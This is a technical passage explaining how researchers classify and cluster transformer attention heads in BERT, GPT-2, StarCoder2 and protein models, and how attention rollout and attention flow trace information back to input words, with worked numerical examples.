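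Because a head's output is a weighted sum, the contributions of mixed patterns add. If a head gives 60% of its attention to [SEP] and 40% to the previous token, "bark" receives 0.6 × (0, 0) + 0.4 × (3, 1), or (1.2, 0.4). When the value vector for [SEP] is zero, a vertical-and-diagonal head acts as a weaker previous-token head. The paper has no single matrix for the heterogeneous class, but breaks irregular matrices down into simpler patterns, including isolated dark cells that it calls instance gates. A direct object attending to its verb would produce one such cell.

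The class names can mislead, however. Both vertical heads in the table are directional gates, but only the first adds anything to the tokens. Kovaleva et al. regard a closed gate as useless, but its output is a rough summary of the passage, like the bag of vectors that Clark and colleagues described.

Bonino and colleagues found their examples in a BERT-base model they had fine-tuned to distinguish eight SARS-CoV-2 variants. The model's tokens were 12-base pieces of the spike protein gene. Vertical lines, diagonals and blocks all appeared, so a model can produce these shapes on input without any English grammar, though some of them may be left over from the model's earlier training.

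### From repeated patterns to an oversized model

Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that even BERT-base is "significantly overparametrized", meaning that it has many more parameters than it needs. Their evidence was that the same patterns recur in different heads and that disabling heads often does not reduce performance. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues argued that removing heads has little effect because many have learned the same pattern.

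*Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) makes the same inference about GPT2-XL, a large decoder model. It shows attention matrices from three random heads in one layer, which look very similar, with the usual diagonal and vertical lines, and concludes that the model has more heads than it needs.

Some repetition is inevitable with only five classes, because sorting 144 heads into them puts at least 29 in one class, however different the heads are. A previous-word head and a next-word head are both diagonal, and a head that attends to [CLS] and one that attends to [SEP] are both vertical. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* gives stronger evidence of repetition, because it compares the attention weights themselves and finds that adjacent layers are similar. It also proves that two heads with random weights should attend quite differently, so this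 similarity must come from training.

But two heads with similar attention aren't necessarily duplicates, because their value matrices can differ. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that attend similarly but have opposite effects. The model had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and make the model more likely to produce it. Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to names but make the model less likely to produce them.

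To check this, the researchers fed names through each head's value and output matrices. For each name mover, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, the figure was 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head. A classifier given only attention matrices could not tell name movers from negative heads, and merging the two would cancel their effects.

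*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirmed from the weights alone that the three heads copy names and the other two suppress them. It also found that each of the five performs many other operations, so a head that looks redundant on one task may do something different on another.

Heads can also divide a task between them. Induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the likelihood of "B" after "A B … A". GPT-2 small has two of them in layer 5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the features that each one contributes to the layer's output. It found that head 5.1 specialises in cases where at least two tokens repeat, such as "A B C … A B", while head 5.5 mainly handles shorter matches.

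Comparing weights directly is one way to look for true duplicates. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, score how much the directions used by two heads overlap. In GPT-2 small, the score is 64 if both heads write into the same directions and 0 if they share none, while random directions would give about 5.3. A low score for two heads with the same attention pattern would be evidence that they aren't redundant, but a high score wouldn't prove that they are. The score ignores signs, so a head that promotes a name and one that suppresses it could score 64.

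Overlap between heads also does not necessarily mean that a model has too many of them. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* reports that changing the attention mechanism reduced redundancy, but using fewer, wider heads did not. The repeated patterns in BERT are a good reason to test whether its heads are interchangeable, but showing that the model is oversized requires removing heads and measuring the effect.

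## Clustering heads by algorithm, from BERT to later models

Kovaleva and colleagues identified their five classes by eye, then labelled about 400 matrices by hand to train a classifier to count how many fell into each class. A clustering algorithm needs no labels because it groups heads with similar measurements. Researchers then look for what the heads in each group have in common. They still have to decide what to measure and usually how many groups to form, and both decisions affect the result.

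### Distance features and K-means

In *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), Guan, Leng and colleagues clustered the 384 heads of a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They averaged each head's attention over 1,000 SQuAD examples.

They reduced each head to 21 numbers. Four are the shares of attention that go to [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods, and one is the share that tokens give themselves. The other 16 sort the remaining attention by distance. For an input of *L* tokens, each covers a window of *L*/16 distances:

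$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\ \sum_{t=iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} \alpha_{s,\,s\pm t}$$

Here *s* is the attending token and *t* is the distance to the attended token in either direction. The 21 numbers sum to 1.

The two "dogs bark" matrices from the first section show how this separates heads. With a single feature for all special tokens and one for each distance, their rounded numbers are:

| Matrix | Special tokens | Self | One token away | Two tokens away |
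|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Vertical | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The features miss some differences between heads. A previous-word head and a next-word head get the same numbers, because the formula adds attention in both directions. In a 320-token input, the nearest window covers 20 tokens, so attention to a neighbouring word looks the same as attention to a word 15 places away. No feature records which sentence a token belongs to, so none directly identifies a block pattern.

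The researchers then clustered the heads with K-means. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They set *k* to 4 because a two-dimensional plot of the heads seemed to show four groups.

| Type | Where the attention goes | Share of heads (%) | Mainly found in |
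|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant words, little to special tokens | 26.0 | Lowest layers |
| Diagonal | Nearby words, some to special tokens | 25.6 | Almost all layers |
| Dense and vertical | Distant words and special tokens | 34.1 | Middle layers |
| Vertical | Mostly special tokens | 13.3 | Higher layers |

These shares add up to only 99%. The published diagonal share is probably a misprint, because a share of 26.6%, or 102 heads, would bring the total to 384 heads.

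Guan and colleagues judged that the clusters match the hand-made classes well. The vertical and diagonal types do match, but the dense type has no exact counterpart, since a head that spreads its attention over distant words could count as heterogeneous or, if the spread is even enough, as a block. Part of the agreement also follows from the design, because the researchers based their features on patterns from earlier studies.

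To check stability, the researchers refitted the clustering ten times on random halves of the data. Between 94% and 96% of the heads always landed in the same cluster, both in the pre-trained model and in versions fine-tuned on three tasks. Three or five clusters were also stable, but the researchers could not interpret them, so the choice of four depended on interpretability as well as stability.

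### Removing one type at a time

Guan and colleagues also disabled all the heads of one type and measured accuracy on SQuAD without retraining the model. In one version they set the heads' attention weights to zero, so the heads contributed nothing. In another they made the weights equal, so each head passed on an average of the whole input. The intact model scored 82.9%.

| Type | Accuracy with weights at zero (%) | Accuracy with equal weights (%) |
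|---|---|---|
| Dense | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Diagonal | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Dense and vertical | 73.3 | 9.1 |
| Vertical | 81.4 | 53.2 |

The model can't answer questions without its diagonal heads. Their number doesn't explain this, since the dense-and-vertical type has more heads and removing it lowers the score by less than 10 points. The results for vertical heads fit the no-op hypothesis, which holds that they normally add very little. Disabling them lowers the score by only 1.4 points, but making them pass on an average of all the words lowers it by almost 30.

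Guan and colleagues concluded that the exact weights in dense heads are trivial, because accuracy fell by less than 10 points when they made the weights equal. But removing the dense heads did less harm than equalizing their weights. The model evidently depends little on these heads for SQuAD, but an even average is not a good substitute for what they compute.

Another test separated attention within a sentence from attention between sentences. Accuracy fell to 17.0% when diagonal heads could no longer attend within a sentence, but stayed at 82.3% when they could no longer attend across sentences. When only the dense-and-vertical heads could attend across sentences, the model scored 75.5%, compared with 10.1% when only the diagonal heads could. So the dense-and-vertical heads seem to carry most of the information between sentences, even though they also give much of their attention to special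 tokens.

### Several roles in one head

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether each head attended to nearby tokens (local), grammatically related tokens (syntactic), tokens in the same sentence (block), or [CLS] and [SEP] (delimiter). A head could pass any number of these tests, whereas k-means puts every head in exactly one group.

For each role and each attending token, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The local sieve contains the token itself and two neighbours on each side. For the syntactic role, a parser finds the tokens linked to the attending token as subject, direct object, adjective modifier or adverb modifier. The score compares the average weight inside the sieve *S* with the average weight over the whole input of *n* tokens:

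$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}}$$

Suppose a token in a 40-token input gives a total of 0.6 of its attention to [CLS] and two [SEP] tokens. The average weight in the sieve is 0.2 and the average over the input is 0.025, so the score, which is their ratio, is 8. Evenly spread attention would score 1.

Pande and colleagues trained their own BERT-base and fine-tuned it on QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2. They computed the scores on 1,000 inputs per task and gave a head a role only if its mean score was significantly above 3 in a one-tailed test at the 5% level. For example, if the 1,000 scores have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the mean is 0.19 and the mean has to exceed 3.31. The test helps avoid giving a role to a head whose mean is high only because of a few unusual inputs.

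In practice, the threshold matters more than the test, because with 1,000 inputs it was rarely in doubt whether a head scored above or below 3. Only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. The researchers chose 3 because the average score was about 2.8. This threshold is stricter for shorter inputs. A local head needs to have 37.5% of its attention within its five-token sieve in a 40-token input, but only 12% in a 128-token one.

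The block role raises a further problem. If an input consists of two 20-token sentences, a head that never attends outside the current sentence has an average weight of 1/20 in the sieve and 1/40 overall, which gives a score of 2. If the sentences differ in length, the average score over all tokens stays near 2. Almost no head could qualify under the published formula, yet Pande and colleagues found block heads in all three two-sentence tasks. They may have counted the padding tokens that fill short inputs up to a fixed length, which would raise the scores for every role.

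On average over the four tasks, 73.4% of the heads had the delimiter role and 9.4% had no role. When the roles were divided more finely into nine, one head in the QNLI model had eight of them, while another in the same layer had only the [SEP] role. Heads with many roles were most common in layers 5 to 9 for three of the tasks, but in the early layers for QQP. In the last three layers, delimiter was often the only role.

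Allowing a head to have several roles removes a difficulty with the hand-made classes, because a head such as 8-10, Clark et al.'s direct-object head, can then count as both syntactic and delimiter.

Between 42.1% and 88.8% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, depending on the task, with a mean of 70.9%. Heads for subjects overlapped mostly with heads that attend to the next token, and heads for direct objects with heads that attend to the previous one. Pande and colleagues attributed the overlap to grammatically related words often being close together. But the overlap also makes their syntactic label weak evidence of grammar, because a purely positional head can pass the sieve test. The test doesn't compare each head with a fixed offset, as Clark and colleagues did.

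Fine-tuning changed the roles mainly in the last four layers, where attention to [SEP] fell and attention within the sentence rose. Rogers and colleagues had described the opposite effect, in which fine-tuning makes heads focus on [SEP]. The two accounts come from different models and measures, so it is unclear which holds more generally.

### Heads that match repeated sequences

Distance and sieve scores can't identify a head whose target depends on what came earlier in the text. The best-known example is the induction head. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes how it works with a previous-token head. Suppose a text contains "the board vetoed" and, much later, "the board". The previous-token head adds information about "board" to the vector for "vetoed". When the model reaches the second "board", the induction head's query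 matches that information, so the head attends to "vetoed" and makes that word more likely to come next. In the attention matrix, a longer repeated passage produces a short diagonal line far from the main diagonal.

Proteins also contain repeated segments, often with mutations. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a masked amino acid inside such a repeat. Like BERT, both are encoders trained to predict masked tokens, and each of their tokens is one amino acid. The models predicted the amino acid correctly in at least 99% of cases when the two copies were identical and in about 79% when the copies differed.

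To find the heads that matter for this task, the researchers estimated how much the prediction would change if each head behaved as it does on an altered protein. They kept 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in ESM-C, and gave each one nine scores. Some scores describe the head's attention, such as how consistently it attends at one distance, how strongly it favours certain amino acids, and whether it attends to the matching position in the other copy of a repeat. Others describe its output, such as how much it adds to a token's vector compared with the rest of its layer.

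K-means with three clusters gave these groups:

| Cluster | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 99 | 62 | A fixed distance forwards or backwards |
| Induction | 7 | 12 | The matching position in the other copy |
| Amino-acid bias | 43 | 28 | Particular amino acids |

The clusters in ESM-3 differ widely on some of these scores. The induction score, for example, averages 0.65 in the induction cluster and below 0.05 in the other two. Altering the repeat changed attention greatly in the induction heads but hardly at all in the relative-position heads. The induction cluster is small but has a large effect. In the middle layers, its heads are the first components to raise the probability of the correct amino acid, apparently using information from relative-position heads and feed-forward networks.

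The number of clusters for ESM-C, as for BERT-large, was partly a human choice. One standard measure slightly favoured two clusters, but that merged the positional and amino-acid heads, so Pomerants and colleagues kept three. They had also seen these three behaviours in the matrices before they designed the scores. A statistical test confirmed that the clusters differ on every score, which is expected because K-means used those scores to form them. Stronger evidence comes from separate experiments, which showed that the groups play different parts in the prediction.

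Comparing heads' outputs as well can separate heads whose attention matrices look the same. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all heads in BERT's last layer attend to periods and commas, which gives them similar vertical patterns. For each head, they then computed the dot product of every pair of output vectors from an input's 128 tokens. Across 20,000 texts, most heads had their highest products between tokens fairly close together. Head 8 was an exception and linked identical tokens across the whole text, such as several occurrences of "airport". Clustering based on attention alone would probably group it with the other heads in the layer.

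### Many patterns from one head

Averaging a head's attention over many inputs hides any variation from one input to another. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) clustered individual attention matrices instead. It studied StarCoder2, a family of decoder models for program code, in versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, which have 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads respectively.

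Like Kovaleva and colleagues, the researchers treated the matrices as images, but they had no human labels. They hid half of each 256-by-256 matrix and trained a vision model, a masked autoencoder, to reconstruct the missing squares. To do this, the autoencoder has to learn which shapes are common. Because a few tokens receive most of the attention, the researchers first took the logarithm of the weights. Without this step, the reconstructions failed. They trained the autoencoder on 72 million matrices, then used it to summarise each new matrix as 512 numbers.

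The researchers ran StarCoder2 on Java code with ten kinds of gap, such as a missing variable name, number, operator or line ending, and on random tokens as a control. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, each head produced about 110,000 attention matrices. They clustered each head's matrices separately because the largest model produced 211 million in total. The clusters therefore describe how a single head varies, and a cluster in one head doesn't necessarily correspond to one in another.

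Some clusters showed diagonal bands like those of induction heads, and others showed vertical lines on individual tokens or a mixture of both. Katzy and colleagues also found square-like shapes of different sizes with strong diagonals, which they had not seen described before. The squares did not appear in their examples from random tokens, which showed few clear shapes, so they suggested that squares might indicate meaningful computation. In BERT, however, Bian and colleagues found that random input hardly changed which heads resemble each other. These results are compatible because two heads can remain similar while the patterns of both change.

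Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters. The 7-billion-parameter model had many more heads with varied patterns, especially in its later layers, and the largest model had somewhat fewer than that. A catalogue with one shape per head would describe these varied heads poorly. The method compares whole images, so it can also separate patterns that a person would group together. For example, it put two similar square patterns of different sizes in separate clusters.

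Katzy and colleagues then tested whether the clusters could be used to predict if StarCoder2 had filled a gap correctly. For each of the model's predictions, they recorded which cluster every head's matrix fell into, and they trained a classifier on this list alone. Half of the cases were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between about 55% and 70%. It did best on line endings in the largest model and stayed below 60% on variable names and text strings. Attention patterns evidently carry some information about errors, but usually not much.

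In a final experiment, the researchers ranked heads by their influence on the classifier and switched off varying numbers of the most influential ones. They tested 1,000 predictions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result, for line endings in the largest model, was a net gain of 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. For text strings, the largest gain was 112. Once enough heads were switched off, every correct prediction became wrong. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened after 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and on whether the classifier had linked the heads to correct or incorrect output. When the researchers switched off random heads or heads with little influence, accuracy declined gradually.

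The collapse is good evidence that the classifier picks out heads that matter to the model. The gain is harder to generalize, because half of the test cases were errors by design. In ordinary use, a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose, so switching off the same heads could help much less or even do harm.

### Scoring heads against nine shapes

Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, chose the possible patterns in advance. He compared the heads of three decoder models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine masks, each of which marks the cells where a given pattern allows large weights. Three masks are bands of different widths around the main diagonal, and three are different divisions into blocks. The other three are a combination of blocks and a band, the diagonal alone, and an "arrowhead", which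 is one token's row and column plus the diagonal. The arrowhead fits an attention sink, where nearly all tokens attend to the same one.

The score for a mask *M* and an attention matrix *A* is

$$\tilde{s}_M(A) = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights outside the mask}}{\text{sum of all squared weights} \times (1-\rho_M)^{3/2}}$$

where $\rho_M$ is the share of cells that the mask covers. A low score means a good fit. The last factor penalises large masks, which would otherwise fit almost anything. Before scoring, an algorithm searches for the order of tokens that gives the best fit, applying the same order to rows and columns. A head's label for a given text is the mask with the lowest score.

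In the vertical "dogs bark" matrix, where every token attends to [SEP], the arrowhead covers 10 of the 16 cells. The squared weights outside it sum to 0.0215 out of 2.94, so the score is 0.0215 / (2.94 × 0.23), or 0.03. The diagonal mask covers four cells and scores 1.08, a much worse fit.

Ermakov scored every head on 20 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens. The arrowhead was the best fit for 69% of head-passage pairs in GPT-2, 67% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the others were blocks, which dominated the first three or four layers of each model. The name "block" is misleading here, because most of these heads attend to a wide neighbourhood of each token, not to a particular sentence or section.

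Arrowhead labels were also the most stable. Heads that usually had this label received it on 96% to 99% of the passages, depending on the model, while other heads received their usual label on only 64% to 74%. Labels from a single text would therefore be fairly reliable for identifying which heads have a sink, but much less reliable for classifying the other heads.

Reordering the tokens made little difference in the two smaller models, but it changed 23% of the labels in Qwen2.5-7B. In five of the 20 passages, all beginning with "The", the sink was not the first token. Fewer than 2% of the heads fitted the arrowhead in those passages in the original word order, and reordering restored the label.

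Ermakov tested the method on artificial heads of known types, 20 of each. It correctly classified all the sink heads and 15 of the local heads. But it classified every head in which tokens attend mainly to themselves as a narrow band, so it can't separate these two types in real models.

The arrowhead dominates partly because of how the patterns are scored. Suppose that every token in a long text gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink and 0.4 to the previous word. Squaring turns these into 0.36 and 0.16, so 31% of the total falls outside the arrowhead and 69% falls outside a narrow band. The head is therefore labeled an arrowhead, although it also carries information from each word to the next. Pande and colleagues' method could give such a head both roles.

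### Training the same model again

These catalogues describe particular trained models. Training starts from random weights, so a second run might produce different heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this on small GPT-style decoders. They trained 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers, 50 times each, or 5 times for the largest.

To compare two runs, they took a head *h* from one run and looked for its best match among the heads *g* in the same layer of the other. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two attention matrices, averaged over a set of prompts *P*:

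$$s(h) = \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_g(p)\big)$$

They then averaged this over all the other runs. Taking the best match is necessary because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

In a design with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. This dip in the middle layers appeared across the larger designs and was greater in models with more layers. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose slightly but the dip remained. Heads in the same layer also differ most from each other in the middle layers, which partly explains the dip, since a good match is easier to find in a layer where many heads are alike.

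Two heads can have a high similarity score and still do different things, because large weights dominate cosine similarity. In a model with strong attention sinks, even a score of 0.70 therefore points to substantial differences. Scores also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop probably comes from matrix size alone, because the first token in a decoder always attends to itself with a weight of 1, and this fixed entry counts for more in a small matrix.

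The training method also affects how closely heads match across runs. Bali and colleagues trained the eight-layer model above with Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting weights. When they used AdamW, a variant that keeps the weights from growing too large, heads in the deeper models matched much better across runs, and the models predicted text about equally well. The vectors that each layer passes on after adding the heads' outputs were more alike across runs than the heads were, although the researchers used a different similarity measure for them. Different sets of heads can apparently build similar representations.

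The same type of head can appear in every training run but in different places in the model. Trott followed previous-token heads through the training of Pythia, a family of decoder models, using nine runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, he measured the average attention to the preceding token. At every size, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves from different runs had an average correlation of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher values.

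Their positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. According to Trott, induction heads also appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training, and tend to be at similar relative depths. Both types of head are closely tied to predicting the next token from earlier ones, which may be why training produces them reliably.

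A label such as "head 8-10" for BERT's direct-object head therefore probably applies only to the weights that Google released. A retrained BERT might well develop a similar head, but there is no reason to expect that head to have the same number. Neither Bali and colleagues nor Trott tested this directly, because they trained or analysed only decoders.

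## Abnar and Zuidema: tracing attention back to the input words

The catalogues so far describe a head by the tokens it attends to. In layer 1, these are also the input words its information comes from, because each incoming vector represents a single token. From layer 2 on, the incoming vectors also contain information from other tokens. If "bark" took in information from "dogs" in layer 1, a head in layer 8 that attends to "bark" may be passing on information about "dogs". An attention matrix from a high layer therefore shows which positions a head attends to, but not which input words the information came from.

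Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to estimate how much each input word contributes to a vector in a higher layer, using only the attention weights. Researchers at ETH Zurich had already used a different method to measure how much BERT mixes information from different input words.

### How much the words mix

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position *j* after layer *l*, they computed how strongly it would respond to a small change in each input vector $x_i$, and divided by the total over all inputs:

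$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The shares for each position sum to 1. The researchers called the method Hidden Token Attribution and applied it to 21,723 tokens from the paraphrase task MRPC, using BERT-base without fine-tuning.

| After layer | Median share of a token's own input (%) | Tokens for which another input has a larger share (%) |
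|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 30 |

A share of 10.7% is still large compared with the average of about 1.6% for each of the other tokens in a 58-token input, the average length in this test. The mixing is also mostly local. The nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although distant words contribute more in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

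Even after mixing, a vector in a high layer usually still identifies the word at its position. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from final-layer vectors back to input vectors, then picked the closest input vector in the same example. This found the right token 93% of the time. Most of the vector's content may still come from other tokens, however. A head in layer 7 that gives all its attention to the previous token receives a vector in which that token's own share is typically only about 14%.

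### What happens to the five patterns

In *Telling BERT's full story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer applied the same measure to the output of each separate head, using 1,800 MNLI examples of at most 64 tokens. They first checked the measure within a single layer, where the attention weights should show fairly well what a head takes from its incoming vectors. The correlation between the weights and the measured contributions of those vectors was above 0.7 in all but two heads, and above 0.85 in 90% of heads.

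The agreement did not hold for contributions traced back to the input words. After only four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median correlation was below 0.25.

In the traced contributions, heads that Kovaleva et al. would class as vertical, diagonal or combined looked much like heterogeneous heads, except that words near the diagonal still tended to contribute the most. Block patterns remained in the first four layers, but the researchers saw none in later layers. The early block patterns make sense if early heads mostly attend within a sentence, because each sentence's vectors then contain little from the other sentence, and a block head in layer 4 still draws on only one sentence.

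The five classes still accurately describe what a head does with the vectors it receives, but they are a poor guide to which words those vectors carry information from. For example, a previous-token head in layer 10 attends to the previous position, but its output draws on much of the passage.

Pascual and colleagues also concluded that BERT stores general context in [SEP] and that vertical heads collect it from there, which is the storage explanation that Clark and colleagues had doubted. The traced contributions show that the vector for [SEP] contains information from many words, but not that the information matters. The shares for each head sum to 1 however small its output is, so a vertical head that adds almost nothing still gets a full set of shares. The finding is therefore compatible with the no-op hypothesis.

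BERT's heads attend mostly to earlier tokens in the lower layers and to later tokens in the higher layers. German and Arabic versions of BERT follow the same trend. The researchers compared this to reading from left to right. But when attention is traced back to the input words, the contributions of earlier and later words are much more balanced, because the later tokens that high-layer heads attend to already hold information about earlier words.

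### Adding the residual connection

Hidden Token Attribution needs gradients through the whole model. Abnar and Zuidema wanted a simpler tool that uses only the attention matrices. They averaged the matrices of all heads in a layer into a single matrix *W* and represented the vectors entering layer *l* + 1 as $V_l$. If a layer did nothing but add the attended vectors to the existing ones, its output would be

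$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has 1 on the main diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The rows of *W* + *I* sum to 2, so they divided by 2:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Half of each token's new vector then comes from its old vector, through the residual connection, and half from the tokens it attends to.

Suppose that a two-token input passes through two layers with these averaged attention matrices:

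$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual connection gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Rollout and flow

Information can travel from an input token to the first token in the top layer by two paths, one through each token in the middle layer. The two methods combine the weights along these paths differently.

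Attention rollout treats each weight as a proportion. If 70% of a vector comes from a second vector, and 60% of the second comes from an input word, then 42% of the first vector comes from that word along this path. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. It computes the maximum amount that could flow between the top token and one input token.

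| Input token | Middle token | Weights on the path | Rollout (product) | Flow (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| First | Second | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Second | First | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Second | Second | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.3 |

The first token's raw attention in the top layer is 0.4 to the first position and 0.6 to the second. Rollout and flow both reverse this ranking. Rollout gives the two input words scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and flow gives them 0.9 and 0.7.

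The reversal depends on the residual connection. Multiplying $W_2$ by $W_1$ without the identity matrix gives 0.44 and 0.56, which keeps the original order. A researcher who gave the residual connection a share below one half could reach the opposite conclusion about which word matters more.

Multiplying along paths and adding them up is ordinary matrix multiplication, so for a model with *L* layers the rollout matrix is

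$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Its rows sum to 1, like those of an attention matrix, but flow values don't, because the method computes the flow to each input word separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available each time. In the example they sum to 1.6, although the pipes leaving the top token have a total capacity of 1.

Adding the minima works here because the two paths to an input word share no pipe. In a deeper model, paths overlap, and adding their minima would send more through some pipes than they can hold. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest total that can be sent without exceeding any pipe's capacity, but it makes flow much slower to compute than rollout. With *d* layers and *n* tokens, the number of steps grows as $dn^2$ for rollout and as $d^2n^4$ for flow. For 12 layers and 128 tokens, these expressions come to about 200,000 and 39 billion.

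### Predicting the number of a verb

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where it is clear which word should matter. They trained an encoder with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", despite the plural "cabinets" just before it. The model made its prediction from the final [CLS] vector and was right 96% of the time.

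To get importance scores that don't depend on attention, Abnar and Zuidema used a procedure they called blank-out. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and measured how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these scores with the attention from [CLS] to each word in 2,000 test sentences, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

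| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention back to the input raises the correlation from 0.29 to about 0.7 in the last layer, which feeds the prediction. In the sentences the researchers plotted, raw attention above layer 3 was spread almost evenly across the words, so its ranking of them carries little information.

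However, raw attention in layer 1 scores 0.69, almost as high as the best score from either method. For this small model, using the first layer's raw attention would have worked about as well as tracing attention through all six layers. The researchers noted the exception but did not pursue it.

Abnar and Zuidema repeated the comparison with input gradients in place of blank-out scores. The last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, so the advantage over raw attention was smaller than with blank-out scores. They considered flow more reliable because rollout follows the weights too strictly, given how many simplifications go into them, while flow only estimates how much of a word's identity could get through.

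In a correctly classified sentence beginning "the article on", with "systems" just before the missing verb, both methods gave high weights to "article" and to the distracting "systems". In a sentence that the model got wrong, both gave a high weight to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. Replacing that noun with a singular name reversed the prediction, so the model had evidently relied on the wrong noun. The reversal is stronger evidence of this than the attention scores are.

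### Results on BERT

The evidence for pre-trained models is much weaker. Abnar and Zuidema fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the film-review task SST-2 and compared its attention with input gradients on 100 samples. In the last layer, the correlations were all close to zero, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across samples, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and the small advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention is uncertain.

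They also gave BERT two sentences with a masked pronoun: "The author talked to Sara about ___ book" and "Mary convinced John of ___ love". They compared the probabilities BERT gave to "his" and "her" with the attention from the masked position to the two people named. In the first sentence, rollout and flow both gave more weight to the person who matched the more probable pronoun, while raw attention varied between layers and didn't match in the last one. In the second sentence, only flow matched. With two candidates per sentence, a random guess would match half the time, so these examples only illustrate the methods.

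The difference from the verb task may be due to the task as well as the model. Whether a verb is singular or plural depends mainly on one noun, while the tone of a film review can depend on many words, some of which cancel each other out.

### What the estimates leave out

Rollout and flow both depend on strong simplifications. Averaging the heads gives each equal influence, even though a head with short value vectors may add almost nothing. If several heads give most of their attention to [SEP] as a no-op, both methods treat that attention as real information from [SEP]. They also ignore the feed-forward networks.

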